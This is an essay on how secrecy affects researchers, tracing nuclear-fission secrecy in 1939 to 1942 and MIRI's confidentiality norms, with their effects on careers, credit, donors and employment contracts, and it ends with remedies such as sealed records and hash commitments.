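Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and reported them in *Nature* on 18 March. At Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn had also found them, as had another team under Enrico Fermi. Three groups had made the same discovery within weeks of each other. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publishing them. Fermi disliked the secrecy but went along with it.

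Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade everyone else to join. British physicists were willing, but Joliot-Curie replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. His refusal was enough to end the agreement, and the Columbia papers came out soon afterwards.

On 22 April 1939, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate that each split uranium atom released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but made a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Fission had been discovered in Germany, and physicists there could have done the same experiment without the French paper. If the researchers in Paris and New York had withheld their results, they might have delayed German work by a few months.

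Szilard had more success in 1940 with a narrower secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi's group measured how many neutrons very pure graphite absorbed and found it promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. Later that year American physicists set up a committee to review sensitive papers before journals printed them, and British and American scientists largely stopped publishing work on fission.

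In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. Allied sabotage and bombing cut off the supply, and Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have looked for a mistake in his own. On this account, withholding Fermi's figure had a larger effect than any delay in the table, because the rival got the wrong answer and stopped looking.

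Historians disagree about how much the silence mattered. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, pointed out in 1941 that boron in the graphite could explain Bothe's result. Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because purification would cost too much. By 1942 the army had also decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave the project far less money than the Americans spent on theirs.

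Fermi and Szilard, meanwhile, kept using the measurement they had withheld. The graphite reactor they designed with it first ran in Chicago in December 1942.

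## What silence costs a researcher's career and credibility

Fermi and Szilard could keep the graphite measurement quiet without harming their careers, because their colleagues knew what they had done and the American government paid for the next experiments. A safety researcher who withholds a capability insight may have no colleagues who know about it, and may later have to apply for a job or a grant without being able to mention it. Most of the evidence about how this harms researchers comes from people who worked at MIRI. They disagree with one another, and they describe the rules they worked under more freely than the ideas those rules kept secret.

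### A year on a closed team

Kwa worked on his MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023, full time for the first six months and quarter time after that. Soares mentored the team loosely, talking to its members for about four hours a day in one week out of six. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa says that Soares saw some benefit in sharing his ideas with the team but shared very few, because he believed that good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thinks the project would probably have gone better with full access to Soares's ideas, though he isn't sure.

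As Kwa understood the rule, the team formed a single "info bubble". Anything Soares told them stayed inside it unless he approved, but they could share their own ideas as they saw fit. The rule was harder to follow than one covering a document or a piece of code, because Soares was trying to teach the team a way of thinking, which was also what MIRI feared would spread to OpenAI. Almost any good idea the members had was therefore partly his. If someone used one of Soares's abstract framings to work out something new, nobody could say whose idea it was. Kwa says that before sharing anything they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which. This discouraged them from sharing at all, which he calls "pretty bad".

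Soares remembers the arrangement differently. In the comments on the dialogue, he said he had made the agreement with one member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others owed confidentiality to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares. He wrote that he had tried to tell the whole team this several times, but perhaps hadn't got it across. Kwa then edited one of his comments to say that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him.

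The team may therefore have kept more secret than anyone required. This worries me more than a strict rule would have, because people who take the danger seriously tend to follow the strictest version of a rule they don't fully understand. The dialogue was meant to help other researchers learn from the project, but Kwa wrote in it that he was being vague in places because he was unsure how much Soares would want him to share.

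Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team in May 2023, found its secrecy requirements "basically reasonable", according to Bird Concept and colleagues. Gillen learned more in those months than at any other time in life, but agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett, a third member, had a view of the overall project somewhere between those of the other two.

Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Kwa had already cut his hours when Gillen arrived, and Barnett recalls that the team began to understand what Soares wanted from them around June 2023. Gillen was also more comfortable than Kwa with vague problems, and he valued Soares's help with research methods in the last few months, which may have given him less reason to resent Soares's conditions.

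Kwa also blames the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. Gillen guessed that the communication problems alone had roughly doubled the time the work took. Soares added that he had never offered close supervision. Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had reluctantly agreed to give it occasional attention. With so many other explanations, nobody can say how much of the failure was due to secrecy.

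Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the team produced something impressive, and then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. One reader objected that the earlier results would already have given information away. Kwa replied that progress in machine learning doesn't depend on what someone could in theory deduce from everything published, and that it is probably most important to hold back the first paper with striking results. He conceded that a way of thinking is harder to contain like this than a specific finding.

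Another reader defended Soares's right to set conditions, arguing that people who doubt his way of thinking is dangerous, or who find the conditions too burdensome, can decline to work with him. But the same reader had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms had been "fairly paralyzing" for some people. The defense is also weaker for junior researchers, who have to accept the conditions before hearing the ideas and so can't judge whether the ideas are worth it.

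### Secrets between colleagues

Kwa's team could at least talk among themselves. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, described stricter secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). As people at MIRI came to expect AGI sooner, many researchers moved to secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

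Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, on the grounds that serious discussion of the subject in this community would make AI arrive sooner. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. The norm thus extended well beyond capability insights to forecasts, and it deprived a researcher of work that could have been shown to a future employer at little risk to anyone.

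The rule about colleagues divided Taylor's readers. One thought it "seems nuts" to keep secrets inside an organisation whose staff already understand the danger, and argued that they need to talk without asking permission if they are supposed to stay ahead of everyone else. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and careful companies all limit information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. The critic accepted this and admitted to not having thought much about how organisations work. Someone with experience of military secrecy said that MIRI's rules sounded normal, and that staff on some projects may not even say the projects exist.

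Taylor replied that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, which would teach nobody much about AI. MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" and nothing more, which would have protected the same ideas and left everyone else free to talk. Conjecture later adopted this alternative. One reader suggested that many MIRI researchers preferred silence because it spared them from working out what they could say. Taylor answered that the policy had been compulsory.

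I think Taylor is right about this rule. The comparison with armies supports dividing secrets into compartments, but not forbidding a question that a colleague can decline to answer. A defender of the policy might say that the questioner can learn something from a refusal, and that it is safer to have strict habits before there is anything important to hide. These points would matter a good deal at an organisation with a lot to protect. In a small research group, the rule also means that two people may work on the same problem in neighbouring rooms until an executive notices.

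### Working without feedback

When MIRI announced its policy in 2018, Soares predicted that privacy would speed up its research. Abram Demski, a member of MIRI's agent foundations team until MIRI closed the team in 2024, disagreed. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI".

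These claims may be about different stages of research. Soares's evidence came from closed retreats, where participants said they thought more freely. Privacy might well help people come up with ideas and then make it harder to find out which are wrong. That difficulty is serious for work on the theory of agents, which researchers can rarely test by experiment.

Near the end of the project, Kwa's team talked to Shlegeris, who had once worked at MIRI. He pointed out enough problems with their research, and with their account of how it would help, that Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The most important was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to expect many easy discoveries. Talking to an outsider sooner might have saved Kwa months. The team could have arranged this, so secrecy wasn't the only obstacle, but it gave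 them a reason to put it off.

Demski also said that his time at MIRI had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. He found it hard to see how such work could do any good. MIRI's researchers had always supposed that if they discovered something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned what. A researcher who publishes can at least see whether anyone uses the result, but one who withholds a capability insight can't tell whether doing so prevented harm or the idea was worthless, since nothing happens in either case.

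He still thinks some work should be secret, roughly dangerous capabilities research. For his own research, he planned to write more on public forums, perhaps produce academic papers, and hold more of his research calls where anyone could listen, though he said this might depend on his next employer.

### Jobs, papers and priority

Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote this. He had spent much of his time applying for grants and jobs but had not yet secured funding, so he invited readers to support him with monthly payments. Several did at once, one of them at $500 a month. A supporter who urged others to join said they had learned important things from Demski's work over the years. Another reader warned that he would need hundreds of supporters to make up a salary if each paid $50, the highest level he first offered.

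These people paid because they had read his work. MIRI's policy had left Demski free to publish a good deal, and a colleague who had spent the same years on the private programme could not have made the same appeal. A public record makes losing a job less dangerous, though the policy was not to blame for Demski losing his.

Employers who can't see a candidate's work look for substitutes, even if they have worked in secret themselves. When Kwa's project ended, he advertised for experienced collaborators, giving as examples of experience a doctorate in something related to computer science or two papers at leading machine learning conferences. A year on his own team could not have produced either. A gap in publications matters most to people at the start of their careers. According to Kwa, almost nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience, so a year without papers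 was a large part of that time. The gap doesn't have to end a career, though. By 2025 Kwa was the first author of METR's widely cited paper on the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

Withholding research is likely to hurt an applicant's chances more at a university than at a nonprofit whose staff already know the applicant, because academic committees count publications and ask for letters from experts who have read them. A referee bound by confidentiality can call the candidate brilliant but can't describe what the candidate discovered.

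Surveys of the field also omit withheld work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) listed research that its compiler had heard of and that someone had recently worked on, and noted that it had not sought out "the secret work". Funders and newcomers who use such lists to see who is doing what will find nothing listed where a private team is working.

Researchers who stay silent can also lose the credit when someone else publishes. The most used of the ciphers that GCHQ's mathematicians found first is named RSA after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2002. Diffie and Hellman won it for 2015. Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ made his work public in 1997. Cocks became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2015, more than forty years after his discovery.

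GCHQ could support its claim with dated internal papers, but Leahy's account of EleutherAI's early work on chain-of-thought prompting rests mostly on what he has said in interviews, and most people credit the idea to Google's researchers. If he is right, EleutherAI gave up credit for one of the most useful discoveries about language models, and its silence delayed the idea's spread very little.

A reader of Kwa's dialogue asked how much credit people like Soares should get for a way of thinking they won't explain. The reply was that outsiders should base that credit only on the researchers' public writing and on what they hear from people they trust who have worked closely with the researchers. This is sensible, but it favours researchers who were well known before they went quiet and those who live near people whom outsiders trust.

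### Donors who cannot read the research

MIRI's secrecy policy also made its work hard for donors to judge. One donor with a background in investment published a long review of AI safety charities every December, comparing each one's research output with its budget. In 2018 the reviewer found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" new that year and called this "very awkward". Donors who fund secret research may be paying charlatans, but refusing to fund it puts pressure on honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money.

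According to the review, an organisation might publish nothing because it has found nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. The reviewer also cited a 2010 case in which MIRI decided not to publish something and, as far as the reviewer knew, never revisited the decision, perhaps because everyone had forgotten it.

The reviewer printed the verdict in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not do so "in good faith" now that it disclosed so little. MIRI also had a large budget and reserves. In the 2019 review, the reviewer made the same decision and also worried about MIRI's isolation. Two academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's decision theory that year. The reviewer thought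 they had missed the point, but they had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work that MIRI was attacking. The reviewer expected secrecy to have made this worse. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers.

One donor who kept supporting MIRI said the policy had changed less than people thought. Even when MIRI published freely, hardly anyone outside a small circle checked its work, and the donor had always relied on the quality of its leaders' thinking. The donor also found it funny that the reviewer feared both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best. I don't see a contradiction, because a donor who can't tell which is true has to worry about both, and neither is a good reason to donate.

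More practically, a researcher funded by MIRI suggested that donors can judge an organisation by what it publishes and treat the hidden work as a kind of overhead. Spending money on secret work doesn't automatically make a charity bad, any more than spending it on management does. This approach works as long as the public output is good enough to justify the whole budget, which was a demanding standard for MIRI by late 2018.

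Larger funders were less troubled. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016, when nearly all of it was public. It concluded that progress had been limited and, tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. After MIRI adopted its secrecy policy, Open Philanthropy added to its existing support in 2019 and increased that award in November. In April 2020 it recommended $7,703,750 over two years, or nearly $3.9 million a year. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and said that, with smaller awards from two other funders, it was in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

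So the funder offered much more when it couldn't read the research than when it could. That doesn't mean secrecy attracted the money, since opinions of MIRI had improved in between. One forum user recalled that the published paper on logical induction had persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its support. In explaining the 2020 grant, the funder said that a committee's combined judgements set the amount and that it saw the pros and cons much as before. It didn't mention anyone reading the private research. On this evidence, an organisation with a good public reputation can use that reputation to attract funding for some years after it stops publishing, but a new group that started out in secret would have no reputation to rely on.

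MIRI was also still able to hire. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and had a ninth starting in February, close to its target of ten. It also said that donors had helped it double the size of its alignment research team. Its recruitment workshops gave MIRI and potential recruits another way to judge each other, but a researcher working alone can't do the same.

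The argument about donors came up again during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, when a forum user said that withholding work might be reasonable for an organisation that asks a few rich donors for money, but seemed a poor way to appeal to the public. They suggested that for any project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent, the general type of work, whether it was still going and whether it had had any effect.

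MIRI's employee replied that the organisation was looking for donors willing to back many unusual attempts, most of which would fail, without a detailed justification for each. The employee said that people who wanted to buy a specific, measurable result should give MIRI less, and that their hesitation was legitimate. The reply was honest, and it shows that secrecy had become only a small part of the problem, since MIRI would have been hard for outsiders to assess even if it had kept nothing secret.

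### Ideas that belong to an employer

People who work at a frontier lab may also lack the right to withhold an idea. Technology companies usually ask employees to sign contracts that give the company any inventions connected with their work. These contracts often define inventions to include methods, know-how and ideas, and many require employees to report them to the company promptly.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, limits such clauses. A company can't claim an invention that an employee develops entirely in their own time without using its equipment or trade secrets. But this protection doesn't apply if the invention relates to the company's business or to research it is doing or demonstrably expects to do. At an AI lab, this exception covers nearly any capability insight, so a better way to train language models belongs to the lab even if an employee thought of it at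 home. The law also lets a company require employees to disclose, in confidence, everything they invent while employed there.

An employee who keeps an insight from the public is doing what their contract requires, but keeping it from the company may breach that contract. Whistleblower laws are unlikely to protect someone who withholds an idea from their manager, since those laws cover people who report a danger to the authorities.

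There is no known public case of an AI lab disciplining or suing someone for withholding a capability insight on safety grounds. Such a case would be hard to prove, because the company would first have to learn that the idea existed. The nearest precedent comes from ordinary software. In 1996, Evan Brown, a programmer at a Texas telecommunications company, told his employer that he had worked out a way to turn old machine code into a modern programming language and wanted to keep the rights. He had not written it down. When he refused to disclose it, the company fired him and sued. A court ruled that the company owned the idea under his contract, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2004. A judge might feel more sympathy for a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe than for Brown, who wanted to profit from his idea, but the contract terms would be the same.

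He got into trouble because he mentioned it. A lab researcher who says nothing runs very little legal risk but can never get any credit.

### Ways to earn credit for unpublished work

The simplest remedy is a trusted reader who has the expertise to judge an idea and will keep it secret. People have tried this informally. Shlegeris did it for Kwa's team, although late, and his criticism was useful because he had no stake in the project. Such a reader can also write the researcher a reference. But each additional reader might leak the idea, and the people best able to judge a capability insight tend to work at the companies the researcher is hiding it from. A lab employee who showed an idea to an outside friend might also breach their contract.

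Sealed records can protect a researcher's claim to have made a discovery first, without anyone having to read them. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes from scientists since the eighteenth century. In spring 1939, Joliot-Curie's group turned down Szilard's request for secrecy. That October, the group deposited an envelope about nuclear chain reactions, which the academy opened after the war. Szilard's secret patent protected his own claim in a similar way.

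A researcher can keep an idea private and still prove later that they had it, by publishing a hash of a document that describes it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. If another group later announces the idea, the researcher releases the document, and anyone can run the procedure to check that it matches the published string. Adding random text to the document before hashing it stops people from guessing a short idea and testing their guesses. Computer security researchers have long used this method to show that they found a flaw before they could safely describe it.

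No safety researcher is publicly known to have used this method to establish a claim to a withheld capability insight, although it is free and takes a few minutes. It shows that someone had an idea but not that the idea worked, and a dishonest person could publish strings for fifty different guesses and reveal only the one that proved right. Announcing that a string records a dangerous idea also tells everyone that there is something to look for. For a lab employee, the string would later prove that they had kept the idea from the company. The method helps only once somebody else publishes the idea, so it can't help a researcher who needs a job before then.

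Funders could also judge confidential work directly. The reviewer of AI safety charities suggested in 2018 that major donors might read MIRI's private research and vouch for it to smaller ones, but had no sign that any were doing so. Governments fund research this way. Weapons laboratories and signals intelligence agencies have classified conferences, internal journals and reviewers with security clearance, and a scientist can build a career there on work the public never sees. This works because thousands of people inside the system can read each other's papers and compete for the same promotions. MIRI, by contrast, had only a few dozen staff, and at one time some of them weren't supposed to ask what the others were doing.

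Paying researchers for withheld capability insights would give them a reason to look for ideas that make AI more capable and to exaggerate the danger of what they find. It would be safer for funders to reward a researcher's work as a whole, including the public parts, and to treat a confidential result as one item in an application. The 2025 suggestion to report the hours, type and status of each secret project would help funders do this while revealing very little. As far as the public record shows, MIRI has not adopted it.
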